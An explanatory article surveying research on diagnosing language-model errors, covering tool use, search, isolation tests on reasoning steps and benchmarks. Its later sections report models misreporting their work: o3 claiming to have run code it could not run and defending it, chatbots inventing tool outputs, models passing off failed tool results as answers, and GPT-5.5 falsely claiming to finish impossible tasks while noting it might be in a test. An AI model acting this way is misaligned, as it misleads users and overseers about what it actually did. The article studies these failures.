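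Tong and colleagues also tested whether code leaves out information that reasoning in words would include. They had models translate their programs into words, then used the translations as hints for the original questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 39% of questions correctly without a hint, 52% with the translated program and 56.5% with its own reasoning in words. Across the models they tested, the difference between the two kinds of hint was not statistically significant, so the programs seem to have contained most of the useful information.

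The six models, among them GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were not the strongest of their time. Tong and colleagues also tested two stronger models on a smaller set of problems. GPT-5.4 scored 41% when it simulated its code and 54% when a computer ran it, less than half the gain in the main test. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73% and 78%, but these figures aren't strictly comparable because they cover different numbers of problems (158 and 138). Stronger models seem to make fewer execution errors. In the main test, running the code helped more as problems got harder, as one would expect if small errors accumulate over long calculations.

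### What search repairs

Search can also be tested by substitution, but more can go wrong. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025, results updated August 2026) tested the search tools built into four models. The test used 783 questions about facts from before the models' training ended and 288 questions whose answers had changed since then, such as who currently holds a certain post. The 288 questions resemble the one about today's exchange rate.

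| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, built-in search | Current facts, built-in search | Current facts, search results supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |

When Claude Haiku 4.5 used search on 681 questions about older facts, it correctly answered 295 of the 438 it had got wrong without search, but it also got 33 wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Search helps both when a fact is missing from a model's weights and when the model has stored the fact but can't recall it, so the 295 corrections don't show that the facts were missing. To find out which, a tester still has to reword the question or let the model think.

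For the last column, Kale ran a Google search for each question, had the model summarise the top two results and put the summary in the prompt. Accuracy rose by about 19 to 25 percentage points, partly because the models had answered 6–12% of the questions about current facts without searching, and all of those answers were wrong. But that explains at most about two-thirds of the gain for GPT-5-mini and about 40% or less for the other models, so the built-in searches must often have failed to find the right page. The comparison doesn't show whether the search engine or the queries were at fault, because both differed between the two systems.

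Two annotators also read a sample of cases in which a model searched and still answered wrongly. On questions about current facts, they attributed 39–45% of the failures by GPT-5-mini and the two Claude models to a poor search query and 40–48% to outdated or inadequate sources. In the other 11–16%, the model found the right information but still answered wrongly.

A tester can trace a wrong exchange rate from a model with search in the same way, by checking whether the model searched, whether its query named both currencies, whether the page it found gave today's rate, and whether the answer matches the page. Without a record of the search, the tester can paste the right page into the prompt. If the answer is then right, the search probably caused the error. If it is still wrong, the model misread the page or used a rate from its training data.

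### Errors with the right documents

Forced search can also make a good model less accurate. In the test by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 answered 65% of the short factual questions correctly without search, but only 57% when it had to search. It would have scored 76% if it had searched only when this helped, so searching corrected wrong answers on about 11% of the questions and replaced right answers with wrong ones on about 19%. The search tool returned only titles and short extracts from up to five pages, which may have been too little for some questions.

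In one of their examples, they asked GPT-OSS-120B about "Sky Blue", and without search it accurately described the colour. The search results were mostly about Coventry City, a football club with that nickname, and Sky Blue FC, an American women's team. With these results in its prompt, the model wrote about the two clubs, and only 58% of its claims were correct.

In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (Luo, Gema and colleagues, 2025), an older model, Llama 3 70B, also did worse with tools. Its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 88.8% to 77.7% when it was given a Wikipedia search engine and two other tools. Further training in tool use helped a smaller Llama 3 model answer questions about obscure subjects, where it was more likely to lack the fact.

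Supplying documents doesn't stop a model from inventing things that aren't in them. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) put long collections of documents into the prompt and asked about people or things that didn't exist. GLM-4.5 never invented an answer when the prompt was 32,000 tokens long. Granite-4-Tiny, a small model, invented answers to 96.3% of these questions at 128,000 tokens. Most models invented more answers as the prompt got longer. These answers are clearly hallucinations, since the right response was to say the documents don't mention the subject. The test separated these questions from ones that required combining figures from several documents, where a wrong total could come from misreading or miscalculation.

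### Deciding whether to call a tool

When a model has tools, its own output usually determines when they are used. Its prompt lists the available tools, with a description and input format for each. At any point the model can write a call in that format, such as the name of the calculator followed by an expression. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. So the choice to call a tool is a prediction of the next tokens, like everything else the model writes, and it can be wrong.

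Whether to use a tool depends on whether the model can answer without it and whether the tool will help. Wu and colleagues found that models judge both poorly. When multiplying short numbers, GPT-5.5 used the calculator 66% of the time, although it got 99% of the products right without it. By contrast, Mistral Small 3.1 never searched when asked to describe 500 names taken from real chats, although forcing it to search improved about half of its answers.

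Small models also make both mistakes, and which one is more common varies with the subject. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B failed to make a needed call in 39.0% of arithmetic cases, and Llama 3.1 8B in 30.1%. Qwen3-8B's main mistake in arithmetic was making needless calls, which it did in 38.2% of cases, but on factual questions it more often missed needed ones.

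*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that models sometimes call tools that can't help. When every available tool was irrelevant to the question, leading models still called one 19.8% of the time on average, and the rate for open models reached 37.5%.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that telling models to use tools less often also suppressed calls on hard tasks that needed them. Asking models to reason before deciding whether to call a tool removed some needless calls. However, it also led Llama 3.1 8B to write that it was going to call a tool and then fail to produce a valid call, and the model's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

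A model's activations may be a better guide to whether it needs a tool than its own judgement. Wu and colleagues trained probes on models' activations to predict which questions the models would get wrong without a tool. For most of the models, the probes were more accurate than the model's own answer about whether it needed help. When they used a probe to choose which names GPT-OSS-120B should look up, the model searched for 72% of them instead of 30%, and its score rose from 72% to 76%. But on products of short numbers, a probe allowed the calculator for only 4% of problems, and the score fell from 100% to 91%. Predicting whether a tool would help was even harder, because that also depends on what the tool returns.

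When a model fails to use a tool it has, the resulting error can look like a missing ability. Suppose a model has a calculator but multiplies two 12-digit numbers without it and gets the product wrong. If it reliably gets such products right when told to use the calculator, this isn't a capability error for that setup. The model needs a better instruction, or better training in when to call the tool.

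### Right answers without a sound derivation

A tool can also correct the final answer while making the reasoning worse. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested this in *From Proof to Program*, using competition mathematics problems where Python helps but isn't enough for a full solution. For example, a problem may ask for the smallest possible value of an expression. A model with a code interpreter can try many inputs, see that none gives a result below 4, and declare 4 the minimum. The answer may well be right, but trying a finite number of inputs doesn't prove that no other input gives a lower result.

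Seven models were tested on 1,000 such problems, with and without a code interpreter. The interpreter raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%, and o4-mini's accuracy rose from 45.1% to 64.4%. When GPT-5 compared solutions that had the right final answer, it judged the reasoning better in the one written without the interpreter 52.4% of the time on average. Solutions written with the interpreter also left out slightly more of the steps in the reference solution (48.8% vs. 46.2%).

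These average differences are small, and two of the seven models don't fit the pattern. GPT-5 preferred Claude Opus 4's solutions written with the interpreter 58.6% of the time, and o4-mini's 50.9% of the time. The types of error changed more consistently. With the interpreter, models made fewer mistakes in arithmetic and algebra, but nearly all made more unjustified leaps and unsupported assumptions.

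Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read 70 solutions that had the right answer but scored badly on their measures of reasoning. In 54.3% of them, the model had used the output of code in place of a derivation. They had picked the most suspicious solutions, so this figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in general. The reasoning tended to get worse as the number of tool calls increased. This may be partly because harder problems lead to both more calls and worse reasoning.

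The substitution test counts an error as repaired once the final answer is right, which is enough if the user only wants a number. But if the user wants a proof, the model has replaced a wrong answer with an unsupported claim, which it may present as established. The tester then has to grade the derivation as well as the answer.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. Telling the model to treat code results only as hints improved its reasoning but lowered its accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% it scored without the interpreter. Further training on pairs of solutions, one with a proper derivation and one that relied on code, worked better. GPT-5 picked the retrained model's solutions over the original's 58.2% of the time, and accuracy rose slightly to 27.6%.

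## How is an error inside a chain of reasoning traced to its cause?

A wrong answer at the end of a long derivation may come from a single bad step. At that step, the model may have misread the prompt, lacked a fact, or had the fact but still written something else. A tester can often tell these causes apart by asking the model about the step separately from the derivation.

### The isolation test

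Suppose a prompt says that a library opened 25 years after Ada Lovelace died and closed 60 years later, and asks when it closed. Lovelace died in 1852, so the library opened in 1877 and closed in 1937. If the model gives another year, the tester reads its reasoning up to the first false statement. If that statement contradicts the prompt, the tester stops there. Otherwise, the tester rewrites the statement as a standalone question and asks the same model in a new conversation.

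| What the model wrote | Separate question | Answer to it | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The library opened 35 years after her death" | None needed | – | Conflict with the context |
| "Lovelace died in 1842" | In which year did Ada Lovelace die? | 1852 | The model had the fact but lost it in context |
| "Lovelace died in 1842" | In which year did Ada Lovelace die? | 1842, or another wrong year | Knowledge gap |
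| "1852 + 25 = 1887" | What is 1852 + 25? | 1877 | A slip in a sum the model can do |
| "1852 + 25 = 1887" | What is 1852 + 25? | A wrong number | The model can't do the sum in this setup |
| Every step correctly, then "1947" | No step to extract | – | The error lies between the reasoning and the answer |

A search tool would supply the missing date but wouldn't help a model that misread 25 as 35. If the model gives the correct date when asked for it separately, asking it for the facts in separate calls before it starts reasoning may be enough. The label "knowledge gap" is provisional, since the model may have stored the date but failed to recall it.

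The test removes the surrounding text, rewords the claim and draws a new sample all at once, so a right answer doesn't prove that the context caused the error. To check, the tester can cut off the original reasoning just before the false statement and let the model continue from there several times. If it usually writes 1852, the original error was due to chance in sampling. If it keeps writing 1842 there but reliably says 1852 when asked without the surrounding text, the context caused the error.

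### Steps the model gets right alone

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, automated the isolation test on 2,500 mathematics problems. They tested two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and used a much larger one, Qwen3-235B-A22B, as the judge. The judge compared each solution with a standard one, picked out the earliest false sentence that affected later reasoning, and wrote the separate question. They define a known fact lost in context by two conditions:

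$$H(\pi(o_k \mid o_{1:k-1})) = 0 \qquad H(\pi(\hat{o}_k)) = 1$$

Here π is the model, $o_k$ is the faulty step, $o_{1:k-1}$ are the steps before it, and $\hat{o}_k$ is the separate question. *H* is 1 if the output contains no false claims and 0 otherwise.

The table gives the results for the Instruct model as shares of all problems. The second column comes from another judge that read the same solutions, and the third from the model after further training.

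| | Qwen3-235B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 66.3% | 64.4% | 72.2% |
| Conflict with the context | 7.1% | 10.2% | 7.7% |
| Knowledge gap | 3.8% | 4.4% | 3.2% |
| Right when asked alone | 22.8% | 21.0% | 16.9% |

According to one judge, 68% of the model's wrong answers came from steps that it got right when given them on their own. The other judge put the figure at 59%. These similar totals don't show that the judges classified individual errors the same way, and their counts of correct final answers also differed.

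The Thinking model solved more problems and had very few knowledge gaps, but it still often failed at steps it could do in isolation. One would expect this as models improve, because better training fills in missing facts and methods first. But two models of the same size are weak evidence for a trend.

Most of the "facts" in this study are also calculations. In one example, a related model correctly listed the divisors of 220 that are smaller than 220, but added them up to 304 instead of 284. If the model gets that sum right in isolation, this shows that it can add, not that it has stored a fact. The error could equally come from an unlucky sample or from noise that grows with length, and the procedure doesn't include rerunning the step in its original context.

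A separate experiment gives better evidence that context matters. Hu, Hu and colleagues added related but irrelevant information to problems. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1% for the Instruct model and from 94.8% to 81.5% for the Thinking model. On two harder sets it fell by 6–8 percentage points. A language model wrote the additions, so a few may have changed the right answer.

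The further training rewarded steps that agreed with the model's other attempts at the same problem. It mostly reduced errors on steps the model could do alone. Comparing attempts can only expose errors that vary between them, so many of the errors that training removed were probably slips the model didn't repeat.

Obscure facts give almost the opposite result. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 answers in which a model stated a wrong fact and then built further claims on it. The questions came from SimpleQA, and when the researchers asked for each fact alone, the models got only 2 of the 111 right. The share of errors that the isolation test traces to context therefore depends heavily on the questions, since models can usually do small sums but usually can't recall obscure facts.

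### Facts known one at a time

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) builds the isolation test into its questions, so there is no need to search the reasoning for a bad step. Each of the 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. For example, one question describes a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. Two further questions test whether the model knows the deciding fact about each candidate.

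Four model families, each tested at two levels of thinking and without search, had error rates from 2.50% to 37.23% when the prompt gave only the candidates' names, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Model | Thinking | All questions | Both facts known | At least one not known | Share of errors with both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.90% | 18.99% | 39.74% | 60.66% |
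| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.22% | 2.62% | 28.86% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.23% | 34.46% | 41.30% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.56% | 6.04% | 27.89% | 45.31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.50% | 2.01% | 19.05% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.15% | 2.59% | 27.27% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.76% | 7.91% | 34.52% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.26% | 6.25% | 37.20% | 53.00% |

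In the last column, Gemini has the highest share of errors with both facts known, but only because both were known for about 97% of its questions. It rarely made errors on those questions. For DeepSeek without thinking, the error rate was only slightly lower when both facts were known (34%) than when at least one wasn't (41%).

When the prompt included a profile of each scientist, six of the eight configurations made no errors and the worst got 3.38% wrong, so the comparison itself is easy. The models could state the facts when asked directly, but often failed to use them when the question gave only two names. Thinking helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, GPT-5.2 slightly and Gemini not at all. Gemini helped write the questions, which makes comparisons between companies less reliable.

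Hu, Tong and colleagues attribute the errors to shortcuts. Training text so often links special relativity with Einstein that the phrase favours his name, even in a sentence that rules him out. They model a prompt as activating two competing pairs of a cue and a relation, one that leads to the right answer and one that leads to the shortcut answer, and derive

$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut answer})}{P(\text{right answer})} \gtrsim \frac{f_{\text{shortcut}}}{f_{\text{right}}} \cdot \frac{c_{\text{shortcut}}}{c_{\text{right}}}$$

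Here *f* is the frequency of each pair in the training text, and *c* is the probability that the pair, once active, produces its own answer. If the shortcut pair is much more common, the model gives the wrong answer.

The derivation assumes that once the prompt has named two candidates, its other content doesn't change their relative plausibility. That is close to assuming the conclusion, because a model that ignores the deciding fact will fall back on learned associations. The researchers also couldn't measure the frequencies in the training data of commercial models. They tested a simpler theory, that models prefer the more famous scientist, but every configuration made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* proposes a related mechanism, in which memorised connections override the prompt early in training and frequently used chains of steps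 later collapse into shortcuts.

A second set of 500 questions put everything the model needed in the prompt, so a search tool wouldn't have helped with any of them. It targets mistakes such as advising someone to walk to a car wash because it is only 50 metres away, although the car has to get there too. Gemini got 3.6% of these questions wrong and DeepSeek 36.4%.

### Invented edges in logic puzzles

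A model can fail a logic puzzle by adding facts of its own, even though the prompt states every fact it needs and the puzzle appears to test reasoning alone. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) reports such failures in graph colouring. A graph is a set of points, or vertices, with lines, or edges, between some of them. The solver must colour the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour, or say that this is impossible. The prompt lists every edge. In another version, the vertices are people at a party, the edges are friendships and the colours are shirts.

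The main test used 500 graph-colouring puzzles, each with eight vertices and four colours. For nearly every model, most errors were claims that a colourable graph couldn't be coloured. The written reasoning often mentioned an edge that wasn't in the prompt. An extra edge adds a constraint, so it can make a solvable puzzle look impossible.

Heyman and Zylberberg checked whether the invented edges would have made each graph uncolourable. In the mathematical version, this was true of 33 of DeepSeek-R1's 39 false claims of impossibility, but of only 17 of Grok 3 Mini's 143 at low thinking effort. In the party version, it was true of 15 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16 false claims. The same problem appeared earlier in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), where GPT-4 claimed non-existent edges when it checked colourings.

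The researchers also ran a test that used only final answers, because an invented edge in a model's text doesn't prove that the edge caused its answer. In graphs with vertices numbered 0 to 7, the models most often invented the edge between 6 and 7. The researchers therefore generated colourable graphs that lacked this edge, where adding it would make the graph uncolourable. Almost every model made more errors on these than on other colourable graphs with similar numbers of edges.

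This is good causal evidence, but choosing graphs that a particular edge would leave with no valid colouring also tends to select graphs with few valid colourings, which may be harder anyway. Renumbering the same graphs so that this edge joined vertices 0 and 1 would have removed the difference.

Many of these errors began with a hallucination about the prompt, and the deduction that followed was sound, but a benchmark that records only the final answer counts them all as failures of reasoning. They weren't necessarily capability errors, because DeepSeek-R1 made its 39 false claims in 1,530 attempts at colourable graphs, so it could usually solve such puzzles. It may still have failed every time on a few particular graphs.

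### One cause per question

Another approach is to write questions that a model can get wrong in only one way. In *PRISM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,448 questions in four groups. They used language models to filter about 33,000 candidates, and then 80 experts checked whether each question's main difficulty matched its label. The table shows error rates for two of the 24 models they tested.

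| Intended cause | Typical questions | Claude Opus 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Invented entities, private information, recent news | 6.35% | 14.04% |
| Wrong knowledge | Misconceptions, ambiguous names, conflicting facts | 13.80% | 25.53% |
| Reasoning | Mathematics, logic and code with all premises supplied | 19.68% | 54.50% |
| Following instructions | Limits on format, length or language | 15.77% | 23.36% |

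Reasoning questions had the highest error rate for 23 of the 24 models. The rates depend on how hard the questions in each group are, so this doesn't mean reasoning is the most common cause of errors in ordinary use. *PRISM* also counts every lost point as a hallucination, even one lost because a true answer was too long.

The benchmark is more informative about how a remedy affects different kinds of error. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on worked mathematics problems cut its errors on mathematical reasoning from 95.0% to 89.1%. But errors from wrong knowledge rose from 43.2% to 67.0%, errors from missing knowledge from 12.0% to 29.6%, and failures to follow instructions from 35.3% to 61.9%. These increases might be smaller with a different training set or a larger model.

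The labels describe the questions, not the errors. A graph-colouring puzzle would belong in the reasoning group because its prompt supplies every premise. Yet most of DeepSeek-R1's false claims that a puzzle was impossible involved an edge the model had invented. A tester still has to read what the model wrote to find the cause of a particular error.

### Finding the step that mattered

People often disagree about where a derivation first goes wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics problems from three leading models. In a pilot, pairs of human annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right, but only 43% of the time on the exact step with the first error. When they discussed their labels, the largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an idea and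 drops it.

Eight judge models also performed poorly, finding the exact step with the first error in only 26% of the flawed solutions on average, and in 38% when they had the correct answer. Having the answer led them to flag more errors overall, but also to flag a step after the true first error more often (35% of cases, up from 21%).

If a judge flags a step after the first error, it can misdiagnose the cause. Suppose a library opened 25 years after Lovelace's death in 1852. A model that hasn't learned when she died writes 1842, then calculates that the library opened in 1867. A judge that overlooks the first error may flag the opening date instead and test whether the model can add 25 years to 1852. The model gets this right, so the judge records a slip in context, although the error came from not having learned the date of her death.

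Judge models can miss flawed solutions when the reference answer is wrong. When Yeadon and colleagues told seven judge models that a solution's own wrong answer was correct, the share of flawed solutions the models flagged fell by 66 percentage points. Reference answers can also be wrong by accident, as they were for 16 of the 99 questions the researchers reviewed closely.

Even a correctly located first error may not have caused the failure. In *GRACE* (2026), 49.5% of the solutions with at least one step unfaithful to the supplied text still reached the right answer, in some cases because the model corrected itself. Conversely, a plausible step may look suspicious only once its consequences appear, as *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out. *DeFA* (2026), a method for diagnosing AI agents, looks instead for the step whose correction would have turned failure into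 success. It leaves that judgement to a language model, which must predict how the corrected run would have gone.

Researchers who corrected the step have had mixed results. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) edited false claims in long reasoning about internet standards, which changed the hallucinated outcome in only 22.5% of cases. The models often reinforced a false claim when they revisited it, so correcting one statement may leave others that support the same claim.

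Sadi and colleagues replaced the first wrong fact in an answer with the right one and let the model continue. This cut the share of answers with a later false claim from 92.5% to 48.1%, but substituting a different wrong fact worked about as well. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the model knew the truth but failed to use it because of its earlier mistake.

### Reasoning that doesn't show the cause

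Except for the paired questions about scientists and the test with selected graphs, these methods depend on what the model writes, which may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 solved logic problems with unfamiliar names for operations such as AND and OR. At a depth of seven operations it gave 31 wrong answers, and every written step leading to them was correct. The isolation test can't be used on such solutions because they contain no wrong step to extract.

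Some companies also hide their models' thinking. For o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Heyman and Zylberberg could read only the explanation that came with the answer, which may leave out the mistake or justify the answer after the fact. A tester can then use Heyman and Zylberberg's other method, which compares error rates on problems where the suspected mistake would lead to a wrong answer and equally hard problems where it wouldn't.

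## Why do models report using tools they lack or that failed?

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop, although it had no laptop and, in those tests, no tool for running code. When users questioned its made-up claims, it often defended them at length. The 71 transcripts include only the cases Transluce found, so they don't show how often o3 made such claims.

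An answer like this combines both kinds of error. The model had no way to run the code, but it stated as fact that it had run it. That claim about how it got its answer is false even if the answer is right, since a model can correctly predict what a three-line program will print without running it.

### Requests a chatbot can't carry out

Users sometimes ask for things a chatbot can't do. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, studied WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a free chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The chatbot could only read and write text, with no search tool, code interpreter or memory of earlier conversations. Language models picked out candidates from 11,429 conversations involving Python, and the researchers reviewed them. They found 450 conversations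 in which the user seemed to expect an ability the chatbot lacked.

The chatbot explicitly refused in 30.7% of these conversations. This is a low estimate, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and missed vaguer admissions. Some of the remaining answers weren't inventions, because the chatbot added a warning or wrote a program for the user to run.

Some chatbot reports of using tools were clearly false. One user asked which of eleven numbers add up to 389. The chatbot wrote a Python script and gave its supposed output, two combinations that do add up to 389. But one included a 6 and the other a 14, and neither number was on the user's list. Another user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, and the chatbot said it had set one.

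Refusals were most common (62.9%) when users asked for pictures, sound or other non-text output. They appeared in 35.7% of conversations about running code, and in only about a quarter of those about reading web pages or doing calculations. A text-only chatbot can describe a web page it hasn't read much more easily than it can fake a picture. But some of the gap arises because O'Brien and colleagues left out conversations in which users asked for a plot and seemed content with a Python script, which makes refusals look more common among the rest.

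Invented answers may also stop users from learning what a chatbot can do. Of the users who expected it to read web pages, 18% did so again in another conversation, while none of the 62 who asked for non-text output repeated that request in another conversation. But users whose requests visibly failed may have just stopped using the chatbot.

### Software that skips the tool

A model may also report a result from a tool that exists but never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 models with simulated tools, such as a weather lookup and a calendar. Models reported a tool result without running any tool in 0% (GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B) to 42.5% of runs (Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B). Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 38.5%. These figures are lower bounds, because the rule that flagged such runs missed about a third of the cases that a judge model found.

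In the experiment that produced the runs, the software changed one detail of the model's first tool call, such as the city in a weather request. That change can't have caused the inventions, because it took effect only when a tool ran.

The main cause was the way the software read the model's output. The model was supposed to write a tool call, wait for the result and then write a line beginning "Final Answer". But nothing stopped it from continuing after the call, so it sometimes wrote the call and the final answer in the same output. When this happened, the software accepted the final answer and ended the episode without running the tool, so the answer contained whatever result the model had predicted. The commercial models had 469 runs in which no tool was used, and in 462 of these the model had written a call and a final answer together.

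The rates therefore depend on the whole setup. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software, but in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. Making the model stop after each call, or rejecting a final answer that follows a call the software hasn't run, would prevent many of these inventions.

Some models still invent results more often than others. According to a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini invented a result in 28 of the 30 runs in which it ran no tool, while GPT-4o mini did so in 29 of 120 such runs. Both had nearly always written a call and a final answer together, but in its final answers GPT-4o mini more often left the result blank, said what it was going to do or declined to answer.

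Invented results can easily pass for successes. In runs without the altered detail, Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool on 94% of the tasks that Gurram could check. A word-matching grader still marked 63.4% of its answers correct, because they mentioned the right city or event. A stricter check against the record of tool calls accepted only 5.6%. Three human annotators, who saw a description of each task but not the correct tool output, also accepted eight invented results in a sample of 85 runs.

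### After a tool fails

A tool can also run but return nothing useful. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, wrote 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems, such as one asking for the balance of a particular bank account. The software forced the model to call the tool, which returned the same unusable result however often the model retried. The main results cover Gemini 2.5 Flash on 688 of the questions. On the other 336, the tool wasn't designed to supply the requested value, so a model could truthfully say that it lacked access.

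Suppose the tool returns "#Zx!!" as the balance. An honest response would be that the account service returned an unreadable value. Sethi and colleagues count a response as dishonest if it presents a value without a warning, whether that value is an invented "$4,182.30" or the returned "#Zx!!". They also count responses that give a false reason for not answering, such as that the model can't access account balances. By this standard, 14.10% of responses were dishonest, and nearly all of these presented a value.

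| What the tool returned | Status the tool reported | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| A redacted value | Success | 45.3% |
| Unreadable text | Success | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | Success | 18.6% |
| Data without the requested field | Success | 14.0% |
| An empty result | Success | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | Success | 3.5% |
| A server error | Error | 0% |
| A timeout | Error | 0% |

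When the tool reported an error, the model always reported it honestly. This is evidence against a general tendency to cover up failures, since a model trying to look successful would have as much reason to hide a timeout as an unreadable balance. The results fit better with a model that trusts the word "success" and repeats whatever appears in place of the value. The 45.3% for redacted values probably includes many such answers, because "The balance is [REDACTED]" also counts as dishonest. A reader would see that this isn't a balance, so the figure probably overstates how often the model invents plausible numbers.

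The model could usually recognise a failure if the prompt asked it to. When Sethi and colleagues told it to write a status line, OK or FAILED, before answering, and listed what counts as a failure, dishonest responses fell to 0.87%. An instruction to verify the result, with no way to declare a failure, reduced them only to 6.54%. The researchers conclude that a prompt needs to name an alternative to answering. The list may also have helped, because it includes redacted and unreadable values. Every question in the test ended in a tool failure, so the experiment doesn't show how often the instruction would make a model report a failure when the tool had worked.

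Developers rarely tell models what to do when a tool fails. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts in nine software frameworks for building AI agents, and none included such an instruction. With the prompt from CrewAI, one of these frameworks, 24.67% of responses were dishonest, although the test procedure differed slightly.

Gurram's experiment with altered tool calls points to the same weakness. If a model requested the weather in London, for example, the software might change the city to Manchester. The tool worked normally and reported no error, so the model could detect the problem only by comparing the result with its request. When the altered call ran without an error, models failed 67% of the tasks that the same model had solved without the change. They rarely repeated the call with the right city. The figures they reported came from a tool, but were for a different request from the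 one they had made.

### Training models to reason

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to reason makes it more likely to invent tools. They wrote requests that each required one particular tool, covering 296 tools. In one condition the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a weather question. A judge model counted a response as a tool hallucination if the tested model made up a tool or used the irrelevant one.

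| Model | Version | Tool hallucinations with no tool | Tool hallucinations with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before further training | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained to use tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained to think, then use tools | 90.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Thinking off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
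| Qwen3-32B | Thinking on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

The two training runs in the table used the same data and rewards, and differed only in whether the model had to think first. The model trained to think invented many more tools, but it also improved more on a test of tool use, where its score rose from 0.22 to 0.45. Without thinking, the score rose only to 0.28. The model trained to think may therefore have invented more tools because it had learned more strongly to call tools of any kind. Comparing the two models when their scores were equal would help to settle this.

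Yin and colleagues also trained the model on school mathematics problems that involved no tools, and its tool hallucinations still rose. Overfitting to examples of tool use therefore can't be the whole explanation. They found that the mathematics training changed the model's activations much more on tool requests than on mathematics problems, but they don't claim to have shown that this caused the hallucinations.

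The Qwen3 results are a cleaner test of thinking, because the same weights run with thinking on or off. The effect was small when Qwen3-8B had no tools, with the model inventing them for about 12 requests with thinking off and 16 with it on. The effect was larger when the model had an irrelevant tool, but the prompt for reasoning models in that condition told them to think and then call functions, so a model had to go against its instructions to respond correctly. Unlike making up a tool's output, calling an unsuitable tool is a bad decision that becomes a hallucination only if the model then states something false.

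This is good evidence that some reasoning training makes small models much more likely to invent tools, and weaker evidence that thinking does so in general. It provides little evidence about the much larger models of late 2026.

Neither remedy worked well. Adding a rule against using tools not explicitly provided reduced inventions in the no-tool condition only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and invented responses reduced them to 55.8%, but the model's score for tool use also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. Sethi and colleagues had far more success with the status line, perhaps because it gave the model something else to write, while the rule only told it what not to do. But Gemini 2.5 Flash also hadn't been through this particular training, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

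### Claims to have finished impossible tasks

Models can also claim to have completed tasks that no tool would help them complete. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave the model an impossible programming task. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 nevertheless did better than GPT-5.4 on most of OpenAI's other programming tests.

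Apollo describes these claims as lies. The published summary gives the rate but doesn't explain how Apollo ruled out that the model believed it had succeeded. GPT-5.5 did nothing deceptive on Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour, but in 22.1% of samples it wrote that it might be in an alignment test, more often than the earlier models did. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the 29% could be too low.

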